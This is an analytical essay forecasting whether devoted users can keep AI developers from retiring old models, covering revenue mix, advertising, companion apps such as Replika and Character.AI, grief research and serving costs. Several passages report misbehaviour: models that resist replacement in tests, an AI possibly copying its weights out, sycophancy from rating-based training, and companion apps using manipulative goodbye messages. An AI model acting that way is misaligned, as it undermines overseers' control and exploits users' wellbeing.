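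The argument based on OpenAI's encouragement is better, but it justifies less than the movement asks for. A company that encourages people to rely on a product has some duty not to withdraw it suddenly. That duty supports long notice, help with switching, and perhaps a refund. It doesn't obviously require the company to serve the model forever, and a company that says it has no plans to do something hasn't promised never to do it.

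Critics doubt that this kind of devotion should count. A model trained to please people makes them want to keep it, and a company that gave weight to that desire would be rewarding whatever produced it. At the extreme, this would favour the model that was best at making people dependent. Supporters can reply that people also become attached to friends and places through pleasant contact, and nobody dismisses those attachments for that reason. The better test is whether the attachment does the person good and whether they would still endorse it after learning how the model worked. Many GPT-4o users' attachments would probably pass this test and some clearly would not, but a developer can't easily tell which.

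*AI Craziness* suggests a way to respect users' choices without settling that question. It argues that OpenAI should have either let people opt in to GPT-4o, perhaps with a disclaimer, or announced an end date and removed it. The essay mainly objects to rerouting, which took the experience away while appearing to offer it. On this view, a developer owes users honesty about what they are getting but can still retire as many models as it likes.

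Other critics oppose retirement for the model's own sake. They argue that nobody knows whether language models have experiences that matter, and that a company should avoid a possibly serious wrong when the precaution costs little. They consider stored weights a poor substitute for continued use, because the relationships around a model break down while it is archived, and a company that could bring it back may never do so. Storing weights costs little, but serving a model to the public for years costs much more, and a small probability of moral harm is a weaker reason to spend that much. Concern for models can also conflict with what users ask for. The #keep4o campaign wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's text-only weights, which would have let anyone alter the model or use it cruelly.

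Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects to the whole approach on safety grounds. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom (2025) accepts that the possible welfare of models deserves some precaution, and he finds the commercial case for keeping old ones understandable, although he considers the attachment to GPT-4o misguided. But he rejects adopting a policy because the alternative might provoke an AI into dangerous behaviour. He argues that if a model is dangerous enough to need appeasing, its developer should never have built or deployed it. He also imagines a company discovering, months after release, that a model can help to build biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, since outsiders could steal them or an AI could copy them out.

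A reader replied under the essay that the company could move such weights to a secure facility with no network connection, let researchers study them for a time, and delete them on a fixed date. That answers much of the second objection, but it would require Anthropic to make an exception to its promise. The first objection is harder to answer. Defenders of accommodation say that Häggström's principle comes too late, because companies already have models that resist replacement in tests. They also say that future models will learn from the public record how people treated earlier ones. And they can distinguish between a policy that a company sets in advance and a concession that it makes under threat, since only the concession shows that threats work. The distinction is sound, but it will be difficult to maintain. If a company repeatedly extends the life of whichever models resist most, or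 have the loudest defenders, it is rewarding resistance, whatever its stated policy is.

For the same reason, accommodation is hard to distinguish from pressure. A company may keep a model because it cares about the users or because it wants to avoid a revolt. Olson criticised political scientists who claimed that unorganised groups had influence because politicians feared they might organise. He pointed out that the claim was difficult to test, since its supporters could explain any failure to act by saying that the group's interests had not suffered much. The claim that a hidden threat lies behind every generous act by a developer is similarly untestable. Still, even widespread genuine accommodation, though pleasant for devoted users, would not show that their devotion had outweighed the controls on models.

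### Where the forecasts part

Most of the disagreement is about facts that should become clearer before the end of 2029. The exception is whether user devotion deserves any weight, because two people could agree on every cost and cancellation and still disagree about that.

| Open question | The controls hold | The controls weaken | Developers give way by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Businesses, and consumers who accept a successor | Consumers who would cancel over a particular model | Anyone, as long as the company can afford some generosity |
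| What does upkeep cost? | New models need the same chips, so old ones remain expensive to keep | Fees from a small group can cover an old model | Little enough for a company to bear without a profit |
| Who holds the weights? | The developer alone | Other hosts have a close match, so users can leave | The developer, which reopens access when it chooses |
| Do users stay organised? | They scatter after each retirement | They keep their members and cancel together | They influence the developer by persuasion |
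| What do models do? | Developers treat the encouragement of devotion as a fault and train it out | Models go on attracting determined defenders | Developers take models' stated preferences into account |
| What does the law demand? | Liability makes attachment a risk to avoid | Penalties or delays make retirement costly | Little, because companies act before they have to |

The answers may not all point to the same outcome. If upkeep became cheap while users remained scattered, developers might keep old models available as a courtesy, without being forced to. If consumers came to provide most of the revenue while chips stayed scarce, a developer would have to weigh the cancellations it would face for retiring a model against the business it was turning away to keep that model running.

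## Who pays for AI models

Consumers still provided most of OpenAI's revenue when the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later told shareholders that OpenAI had "entered the year at 60-40", with consumers providing the larger share, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. A consumer majority therefore wasn't enough to save the model. To save a model, devoted users would also need to provide a large share of consumer revenue and be willing to withdraw it.

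### OpenAI's shift towards business customers

In October 2024 Friar told Bloomberg that consumer subscriptions made up roughly 75% of OpenAI's business, Gulf News reported. She expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026, but it was already higher by August. In November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed that most of the company's revenue now came from businesses, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026).

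Consumer revenue grew throughout. The table below combines Friar's percentages with OpenAI's run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The run rates for 2024 and 2025 come from *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026), and the one for August 2026 comes from TNW. The dates don't match exactly, so the last column is approximate.

| Time of the percentage | Consumer share | Run rate | Implied consumer revenue per year |
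|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 75% | $6 billion (2024) | $4.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 60% | Over $20 billion (2025) | Over $12 billion |
| August 2026 | Just under half | $40 billion | Just under $20 billion |

On these figures, consumer revenue rose by more than half in the first eight months of 2026, while business revenue grew to about two and a half times its starting level. TNW also reported that OpenAI's total revenue rose 20% in July, "with business customers up 32%". If the 32% refers to revenue, and business and consumer revenue were about equal by the end of July, consumer revenue grew by about 10% that month.

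A developer deciding whether to keep a model compares the revenue it could lose with the cost of keeping the model, so a fall in consumers' share of revenue doesn't by itself reduce devoted users' influence. If the number of subscribers triples, they could withdraw three times as much revenue. But growing business demand also makes the chips that an old model occupies more valuable, so the revenue at stake and the cost of keeping the model can rise together.

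When a business pays for an AI model, an employee may love that particular model, but the employer chooses the supplier and would rarely cancel a contract because the model's tone changed.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic depends on consumers much less. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit publicly before listing its shares in the United States. An amended version reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months accounted for $24.5 billion of this, or 74%, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *アンソロピック11月19日にIPO 公開価格1株70〜78ドル、最大644億ドル調達へ* (2026).

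That leaves 26%, or about $8.7 billion, for everyone else, including small firms and consumers. The ordinary consumer share is very likely below 26%. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the large customers include some "prosumers", individuals who use Claude for professional work, but somebody who spends $100,000 a year on Claude is probably running software with it. In June, before the figures were public, EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* put the business share at 80%, which is consistent with this estimate.

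Anthropic told investors that charges based on usage would remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explained that businesses pay most of these charges, and that subscriptions such as Pro and Max bring in additional revenue. Even the subscription revenue comes partly from programmers, who may be loyal to Claude without caring whether it is the same model as last year.

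Anthropic's five largest customers supplied $8.3 billion in nine months, about a quarter of its revenue. On average, each paid as much as nine million people on a $20 monthly plan. One of these customers can raise an objection more easily than nine million subscribers, who would first have to organize.

Some of this business money comes indirectly from consumers. A company that builds an app on Claude pays Anthropic as a business, even if the app's users are individuals with strong feelings about the model. The company might pass on their complaints when Anthropic retires a model. Anthropic lists retiring models that customers have built their work around among its business risks (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If Anthropic kept an old model for these customers, devoted users might benefit, but only as long as the businesses wanted it.

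Less information is available about the other developers. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, much of it on search and social networks that existed long before their chatbots. Their accounts fold AI subscriptions into larger categories, so it is hard to tell from the company-wide figures what Gemini or Meta AI earns from consumers. Usage is a poor substitute for revenue, but it shows where a large consumer business could develop. EMARKETER expected 21.8% of American internet users to use Gemini every week in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 5.4% for Claude. xAI, now part of SpaceX, sells its Grok models to individuals and developers and owns the social network X, which carries advertising. A high consumer share of xAI's revenue would be hard to interpret without knowing how much of it came from X.

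Google and Meta can also afford to disappoint chatbot users because they have so much other income. The same income would let them keep an old model running for years if they thought it worthwhile.

### How much revenue devoted users could withdraw

OpenAI's 0.1% figure for daily use of GPT-4o has its problems, but it allows a rough estimate of the money at stake. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If 0.1% of them used GPT-4o, all paid $20 a month, and all would have cancelled, the annual loss would have been

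800,000 × $20 × 12 = $192 million

The $192 million is under 1% of OpenAI's run rate of over $20 billion for 2025, and under 0.5% of the $40 billion run rate it had reached by August 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI's run rate grew by about $20 billion a year, so ordinary growth would have replaced the $192 million in about four days.

The estimate errs on the high side by assuming that everyone would leave, but it could be too low because some of these users may have been on OpenAI's $200 plan. If one in ten were on that plan, the average payment would be $38 a month and the total about $365 million a year, still less than 2% of the 2025 run rate. The daily count also leaves out occasional users, but the loss would become hard for OpenAI to absorb only if the count were several times too low and nearly all the uncounted users were ready to cancel.

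How large would the devoted group have to be? The share of a company's revenue that it would lose is

k × d × x

where k is the consumer share of revenue, d is the part of consumer revenue that comes from people devoted to the model, and x is the fraction of that money they would actually withdraw. A loss of 5% makes a reasonable threshold, since it is what Anthropic would lose if an average member of its top five left. For OpenAI, k is now about 0.5. If half the devoted money would leave, d has to be 20%. The $192 million was at most 1.6% of OpenAI's consumer revenue at the start of 2026, so devotion to a single model would have to be about twelve times as common as the GPT-4o estimate allows. At Anthropic, with k no higher than about 0.26, d would have to be at least 38%.

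Raising the consumer share doesn't help much. Even if OpenAI's consumer share returned to 75%, d would still have to be 13%. The number of devoted users and their willingness to leave matter more than whether consumers provide 40% or 60% of the total.

A group far below the 5% threshold could still cover the cost of its model. If 800,000 subscribers bring in $192 million a year and their model costs $50 million a year to serve, the developer has a financial reason to keep it unless the chips could earn more elsewhere. The threshold measures whether devoted users could frighten a developer, not whether they could make an old model worth keeping, which depends mostly on costs.

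Investors might also give consumer revenue more weight than its share suggests. The venture investor Jonathan Tower argued that OpenAI's consumer presence could bring higher profit margins (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*). Business customers have started to bargain. Friar told shareholders that these customers had moved on to "focusing on cost per unit of intelligence", and OpenAI has cut its prices. Selling through other companies is also expensive. Cloud providers handled 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, and its fees to sales partners, including those providers, rose by $2.7 billion, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026). A subscriber who pays $20 every month without comparing prices may therefore be worth more to shareholders than a business that brings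 in the same revenue but negotiates.

Brockman thinks OpenAI will be ready to list its shares in 2027. After a listing, a wave of cancellations could show up in quarterly results and affect the share price, so the public could see whether a campaign had persuaded many users to leave or hardly any.

### What advertising rewards

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By August, ad revenue was approaching an annual run rate of $1 billion, according to TNW, and in October OpenAI reported 100,000 advertisers, according to Forlini. Advertising is growing quickly, but in August it was only about 2.5% of OpenAI's total run rate. Spread over 800 million users, $1 billion is $1.25 per person per year, compared with $240 from a subscriber paying $20 a month.

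Advertising matters more for the behaviour it rewards. A subscriber pays the same fee however many messages they send, so each additional message costs the company money:

profit from a subscriber = F − n × s

Here F is the monthly fee, n is the number of replies and s is the cost of producing one. With advertising, income rises with use:

profit from a user who sees advertisements = n × (a × p − s)

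where a is the fraction of replies that carry an advertisement and p is what the advertiser pays for each. Take a hypothetical user who gets 1,000 replies a month at one cent each. On a $20 subscription the company makes $10. It also makes $10 if half the replies carry an advertisement worth four cents. If the user then gets 1,500 replies a month, the profit from the subscription falls to $5, while the profit from advertising rises to $15.

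The contrast between subscriptions and advertising is less sharp in practice, because people who use a service a lot are also more likely to renew. Companies that sell subscriptions therefore also profit from users' attachment, but only until it is strong enough to keep them subscribed, whereas advertising revenue keeps growing with every extra visit.

Advertising doesn't do much for people who want an old model. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI limited advertisements to the free plan and the cheap Go plan. The subscribers who chose GPT-4o were paying for plans without them. A company that depends on advertising wants people to return to ChatGPT, preferably to whichever model is cheapest to run. It would therefore gain from a persona that people love and that it can carry over between models.

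OpenAI also promised not to place advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Many of the conversations that made people love GPT-4o would fall under this rule, so the most devoted users might talk for hours and earn the company very little from advertising. Advertisers also have reasons to avoid appearing beside someone's account of a breakdown. However, OpenAI set the rule itself and could narrow it. Anthropic has so far not sold advertising, and Rijo found no mention of it in the company's filing.

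### How ratings and return visits affect training

A developer can train directly on users' reactions. With enough thumbs-up ratings, it can train a second model to predict which replies people will approve of, then adjust the chat model to produce more of them. The developer can also use reactions to choose between finished versions of a model. In an A/B test, it gives each version to a random group of users and compares how they rate it and how often they come back. The test doesn't change any weights, but a company that keeps releasing the winner will move its models towards whatever brings people back.

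OpenAI used user feedback both to train its April 2025 update and to decide whether to release it, and then had to withdraw the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went with the positive results.

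*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reported that OpenAI had also considered return visits when choosing between candidate models. Users given the winning candidate were more likely to come back every day. The article described similar pressure after the launch of GPT-5. In October 2025, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

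OpenAI has since added some safeguards. After the April failure, it said problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It trained GPT-5 partly on a score that penalised sycophantic replies. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. In its advertising policy, it promised not to optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it.

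In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent, but that it also looked at whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits often are a sign of that, but a count of daily users can't distinguish people who come back because the answers are good from people who come back because they feel unable to cope alone. Tests for emotional reliance can separate the two, but they only help if the company acts on the results when they conflict with a growth target, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

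These measurements give devoted users some influence, though not much. If a company counts ratings rather than people, heavy users have disproportionate weight. If 0.1% of users each rated ten times as many replies as other users, they would supply about 1% of the ratings. The other 99% would come from people with ordinary tastes, and those tastes would shape the next model. Ratings and return visits can preserve a popular trait from one model to the next, but they can't keep an old model in service.

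### Whether consumers will provide most of the revenue again

For this forecast, consumer revenue means what individuals pay plus what advertisers pay to reach them inside an AI product. Consumers dominate if consumer revenue makes up more than half of a leading developer's revenue in its latest accounts or in an official statement at the end of 2029. Revenue from Google's and Meta's older advertising businesses doesn't count as consumer revenue, because including it would make the question trivial.

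Consumer revenue is unlikely to dominate in this sense, with a probability of about 20%. Nearly all of that probability comes from OpenAI, which still gets almost half of its revenue from consumers and so would need only a modest shift. Three years is enough time for one, since the consumer share fell by more than 25 percentage points in less than two years up to August 2026. Anthropic would have to roughly double its consumer share at a minimum, and its management is building the company around business use.

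Business use has more room to grow than personal use, which is the main reason to expect the present trend to continue. A person has little reason to hold two subscriptions to the same chatbot, but a company can give a model more and more of its work and pay for each piece. OpenAI and Anthropic are both focusing on business customers.

Advertising is the most likely way for the trend to reverse. Suppose that by 2029 OpenAI earned $80 billion a year from businesses, about four times the present level, and $40 billion from consumer subscriptions, about twice the present level. For consumer revenue to exceed business revenue, advertising would have to bring in more than $40 billion a year, or about $40 from each of a billion users. That is possible for a mature advertising business, since Meta's revenue in 2024 came to about $50 for each person who used its apps daily. But in August, OpenAI's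 advertising business was earning only about a fortieth of the required $40 billion a year.

Business revenue could also fall short. Price cuts could shrink it even if companies used the models more, and companies could move routine work to cheap open-weight models. Employers might also decide that the savings don't justify the bills. Forlini estimated that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is still very fast, so this is weak evidence of a reversal.

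How consumers regained their majority of revenue would matter a good deal to devoted users. If business revenue collapsed, subscribers would have more influence, and idle chips would be available to run the models they wanted. If the majority came from advertising, most of the new money would come from people on the free and cheapest plans, and the company would have little reason to offer them anything but the current model.

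## Companies whose product is the companion

OpenAI could have lost everyone devoted to GPT-4o and replaced the revenue within days. A companion-first company has more to lose, because its customers pay for attachment. Replika users each build a relationship with one AI character, while Character.AI users talk to many characters, most of them written by other users. These companies have a stronger motive than OpenAI to give way when devoted users protest, but in the three best-known disputes and closures, only Replika gave way, and only in part.

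### How attachment becomes revenue

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Talkie, which has a Chinese version called Xingye, is one of the few with published accounts, because its Chinese owner, MiniMax, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax reported in a draft prospectus that 60% of Talkie's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from advertising, 35% from subscriptions and 5% from credits for virtual items. Subscription revenue had more than doubled since the same months of 2024, while advertising revenue had grown by 13%.

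What a subscriber is worth depends mainly on how long they stay. If a fraction q of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/q months and pays

P / q

in total, where P is the monthly price. At $10 a month, a subscriber is worth $100 if 10% cancel each month and $200 if 5% do. Halving cancellations does as much for the company as doubling the price, so companion companies have good reason to treat retention as their main measure.

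Some apps try to keep users from ending a conversation. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) described a working paper co-written by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. Many of the companion apps in the study responded to goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages, and users then stayed longer, with up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. Longer conversations don't prove that users will keep subscribing, however.

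Attachment also gives users leverage. Nearly all of a companion-first company's revenue comes from consumers or from advertisers trying to reach them. If devoted users supplied 10% of that revenue and half of them, measured by revenue, left, the company would lose 5% of its revenue. For OpenAI to lose the same percentage, devoted users would have to supply 20% of its consumer revenue. The devoted share at a companion company is probably much higher than 10%. If it were 60%, the company would lose 30% of its revenue.

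### Replika, Soulmate and Character.AI

The table compares the three cases with OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o.

| Change | Users' response | What the company did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 | Many described grief or romantic rejection | Let people who had joined before 1 February 2023 return to the earlier version | About seven weeks for existing users; no return for newcomers |
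| Soulmate closed in September 2023 | Many mourned, and tried to recreate their companions elsewhere | Gave about a week's notice and no help with moving | Permanent |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 | Some were highly distressed | Limited them to two hours a day, then ended access | No end date |
| OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 | Devoted and professional users protested | Restored it for subscribers within days | The restoration lasted six months |

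Replika removed erotic roleplay without announcing it. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about minors, according to Boles's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), but adult subscribers in other countries lost the feature too. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) quoted one of them, Travis Butterworth, who called his chatbot Lily Rose "a shell of her former self". Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* noted that some users considered themselves married to their chatbots.

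In late March, Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that existing users could go back to an earlier version of the app. Vice (2023) and Business Insider (2023) both reported this as the return of erotic role-play. Business Insider later issued a correction, because the company said it was only giving these users access to the earlier version and would not support erotic content in future. The distinction made little practical difference to the users.

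The cut-off date let Replika win back the users most likely to cancel, since everyone who had lost erotic role-play had joined before the change. The company didn't have to offer the feature to newcomers, some of whom might be children. Because nobody new can qualify, the group will also shrink, making the exception cheaper to maintain each year. Kuyda had said that only a small portion of people used Replika as an "adult toy". If so, the company made a lasting exception for a minority, which OpenAI later refused to do for GPT-4o. But she had an obvious reason to play down the number, and Vice described sexual role-play as central to many users' experience.

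Replika's users came closer to constraining its owner, Luka, than GPT-4o's users came to constraining OpenAI. The case doesn't count towards the forecast, because Luka is not a leading developer.

At Character.AI the legal risk was much greater. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company acted under intense legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Teenagers probably bring in less subscription revenue than adults, so the company had little financial reason to resist. Keeping its young users, however attached they were, could have cost it far more than losing them.

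Soulmate's users had no leverage over the company, because they couldn't threaten to leave a service that was shutting down. Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* described users who learned they had a week left with their companions. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Most described it as a complex emotional event, and often as a literal or metaphorical death. Syracuse University reported that a few were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught and turned to online forums for support.

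Banks found that people's ideas about what a companion was affected how they coped with losing it. According to Lai's (2026) summary of the study in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, users who thought the persona could move tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to one app grieved its loss as an irrevocable death. This difference also affects users' leverage, since only the first group could credibly threaten to leave a company that was still in business.

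### Why companion companies make unwelcome changes

Do and colleagues compiled 30 disruptions between February 2023 and May 2026 on 19 services, 16 of them dedicated companion systems. They attributed 15 disruptions to safety or legal compliance, 11 to commercial or organisational causes, and five to product development, counting one disruption twice. In eight of the 30, the entire service closed.

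Do and colleagues' collection includes 11 cases in which users lost a whole service, a character or a model. They attributed only one, OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, to product development. This suggests that companion companies seldom discard a companion just because they have a better model ready. The evidence is only suggestive, because the search was not exhaustive and the researchers looked specifically for services that had shut down. They also required evidence of a negative reaction before including most other kinds of change, so the collection can't show how often companies avoid a backlash by leaving a companion alone.

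A companion company can also keep the character and replace the model behind it. When Character.AI introduced its PipSqueak 2 model, users complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities, and many preferred the older models. Do and colleagues classified this as a change of model rather than a withdrawal, because the characters remained. A company that sells relationships therefore has a strong reason to preserve a persona, but it will keep the old weights only if it can't reproduce the persona on new ones.

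### What studies of grief can show about leverage

In a 2026 study, De Freitas and colleagues compared Replika's 2023 update with the launch of GPT-5. They analysed 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT communities on Reddit, covering the 30 days before and after each change. Boles reported that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT's. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also increased. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% of Replika's and 15% of ChatGPT's mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

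The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. This is better evidence that attached users make up more of Replika's community, which matters for the company's revenue, than that each of them felt the loss twice as strongly. A ChatGPT forum includes many people who use the product for work, which dilutes the reaction of those who lost a companion. Reddit users are also more likely than average to be heavy users, and the researchers measured language, not clinical symptoms.

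Do and colleagues measured 19 of their 30 disruptions, using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. They compared each community after a disruption with its own trend over the previous 90 days, and used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider changes in mood. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%. If 5% of posts expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would afterwards. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, with a 95% range from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%.

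The average combines changes that had very different effects. When a company removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than after other changes. That estimate comes from few events, but it indicates that a company can't judge the likely reaction by the size of the technical change.

The odds of stress rose by about 6% and then fell by 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, which would erase the increase in about two weeks. That decline is uncertain, and people who stopped posting may have left rather than recovered. Still, a company with enough cash may be able to wait out the worst of a protest, which is harder for a small company whose subscribers can cancel at once.

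Companies can also reduce the reaction at little expense. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, found that warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, especially among the more attached. Disruptions without practical help, such as a way to export conversations, produced a larger immediate rise in loneliness. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people's reactions also depend on whom they hold responsible and whether they think the loss is final. People who believe a company could still change its mind have more reason to campaign, so a clear and final announcement might spare the company some protest even if it does not ease their grief.

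### How small the sector is

Companion apps have many users but earn relatively little money. Replika reported more than 30 million registered users and Character.AI about 3.5 million daily visitors in 2024, according to Do and colleagues, though registered users include people who tried the app once. Talkie earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, a rate of about $25 million a year. By a generous estimate, GPT-4o's devoted users paid OpenAI $192 million a year, nearly eight times as much, and OpenAI could still afford to disappoint them.

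One market-research firm valued the AI companion market at about $38 billion in mid-2025, a figure that Do and colleagues repeat. That is nearly twice OpenAI's annual revenue run rate at the end of that year, so it can't be the revenue from apps like Talkie and Replika. The firm's category also covers personal assistance, education and healthcare.

Forecasts for 2026 are higher but still modest. Analysts expected MiniMax's consumer products, which include the video generator Hailuo as well as Talkie, to earn about $123 million in 2026 and $3 billion by the end of the decade (S&P Global, 2026). Talkie's share of consumer revenue fell from 89% in 2024 to 49% in the first nine months of 2025. If it stayed at 49%, Talkie would earn about $60 million in 2026, though the actual amount will probably be lower. Even ten companies earning $60 million each would together earn only 1.5% of OpenAI's August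 2026 run rate.

MiniMax's accounts also show how a model developer can outgrow its companion business. Talkie supplied 64% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024, which made it a companion-first company by the definition used here. In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie's revenue was still growing, but its share fell to 35% because Hailuo and model sales to businesses were growing faster. KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million* (2026) described MiniMax as turning itself into a platform for other firms.

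In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax, which owns Talkie, kept about $5 of every $100 of consumer revenue after direct costs, mainly inference and sales commissions, compared with $69 of every $100 from businesses. It also spent $142 million on computing to train models in those months, more than seven times Talkie's revenue. A companion app of Talkie's size can't pay for the development of a leading model, so its owner needs another business, outside investors or somebody else's model.

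### Who else can take a companion away

A companion company that rents its model is still subject to the developer's control, which devoted users were hoping to escape. Janitor AI, a role-play service, lost access to an outside model because of the supplier's terms. Even if such a company promises never to retire a character, it can't guarantee that the character will keep running on the same weights. Open-weight models reduce this dependence on the supplier.

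App stores have a similar power over how users reach a companion. Apple removed SpicyChat from its App Store under the store's policies, and the app later stopped working for people who had already installed it. They could still use the website, which is why Do and colleagues rated the harm to the relationship as low. Losing a convenient way to reach and charge customers could harm the company much more. Payment firms can also impose conditions on sexual content, and a company that depends on subscriptions can't easily do without them. When an app store or payment firm demands a change, devoted users may not get their way even if they persuade the companion company.

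Turnover also weakens devoted users' influence, because a company that constantly loses customers has to please newcomers, who have no attachment to the old version. MiniMax spent $85 million on promotion in 2024, almost three times its revenue, when Talkie was its main product. This shows how much a company may spend to find users, but not how fast it loses them. The next year, MiniMax cut its promotional spending by 31% while its average number of monthly users across all products nearly doubled. If companion companies can grow that cheaply, they can replace disappointed users for less money and have less financial reason to respond to their complaints.

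### Companions from the large developers

Large developers can sell companions without these problems of scale. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, including Ani, an anime-style character. Meta introduced AI characters based on celebrities in 2023, dropped them the following year, and let people create their own. It has since restricted minors' access to AI characters. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI missed that date and postponed the feature.

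More users could become attached to these products without any old model becoming harder to retire. xAI can put a newer version of Grok behind Ani and keep selling the same character. OpenAI could offer adult conversations on whichever model is current, and this might even reduce demand for GPT-4o, since its supporters complained about the guardrails on later models.

General-purpose chatbots already attract much of the demand for companionship. According to a poll that Boles cites, 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chat or social connection. Many of these people don't need a separate companion app. Their subscriptions also pay for help with work or study, so they are less likely than Replika subscribers to cancel over a change of persona.

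### How likely a large companion business is

A companion-first company counts as large here if it has revenue of at least $1 billion a year by the end of 2029. There is about a 10% chance that any will. Talkie's revenue grew by 39% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period of 2025. At that rate, $25 million in 2025 would become about $92 million in 2029. If Talkie instead grew by 159% every year, as MiniMax as a whole did in 2025, it would just pass $1 billion. The possibility isn't negligible, because some AI companies have grown that fast for several years and a new company could overtake Talkie. But the most successful developers have so far found faster growth outside companion products.

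There is about a 2% chance that, by the end of the 2020s, a leading developer will get at least a fifth of its revenue from products sold as companions, whether its own or those of companies that pay to use its models. For OpenAI, a fifth of its annualized revenue in August 2026 would be $8 billion, about 320 times what Talkie was earning in 2025. xAI is a more plausible candidate because it already sells companions, but it belongs to SpaceX, which also earns money from rockets and satellites.

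A large companion company would more likely be a leading developer's customer. If it had $1 billion in revenue and spent 30% of it renting models from OpenAI, it would provide less than 1% of OpenAI's August 2026 revenue run rate. It might be able to pay to keep an old model in service for its own use, but it couldn't pressure OpenAI into keeping one at a loss.

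## What it costs to keep an old model running

Whether a developer loses money on an old model depends largely on how many people still use it. Serving even one person takes a full set of chips, but serving a thousand more adds little to the cost. An old model therefore needs a minimum number of devoted users before their subscriptions cover its cost. Developers don't publish that number, but the way chips run a model allows a rough estimate.

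### Where the cost comes from

To reply within seconds, a developer has to keep all of a model's weights loaded in the memory of its chips, which are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. The memory needed is

parameters × bytes per parameter

where the parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their main models, so take a hypothetical one with 400 billion parameters and one byte for each. It fills 400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used heavily for several years, holds 80 gigabytes. Five H100s would hold the weights and nothing else, but the chips also need room for the conversations in progress, and data centres usually install H100s in servers of eight. A server has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 240 for conversations.

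Call one server loaded with the model a copy. The least that a developer can spend on chips in a year is

chips per copy × hourly price × 8,760 × copies

because a year has 8,760 hours. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, one copy costs 8 × $2.50 × 8,760 = $175,200. The developer pays that even if nobody writes to the model. With 1,000 replies a day, each reply costs 48 cents. With 100,000 a day, each costs about half a cent.

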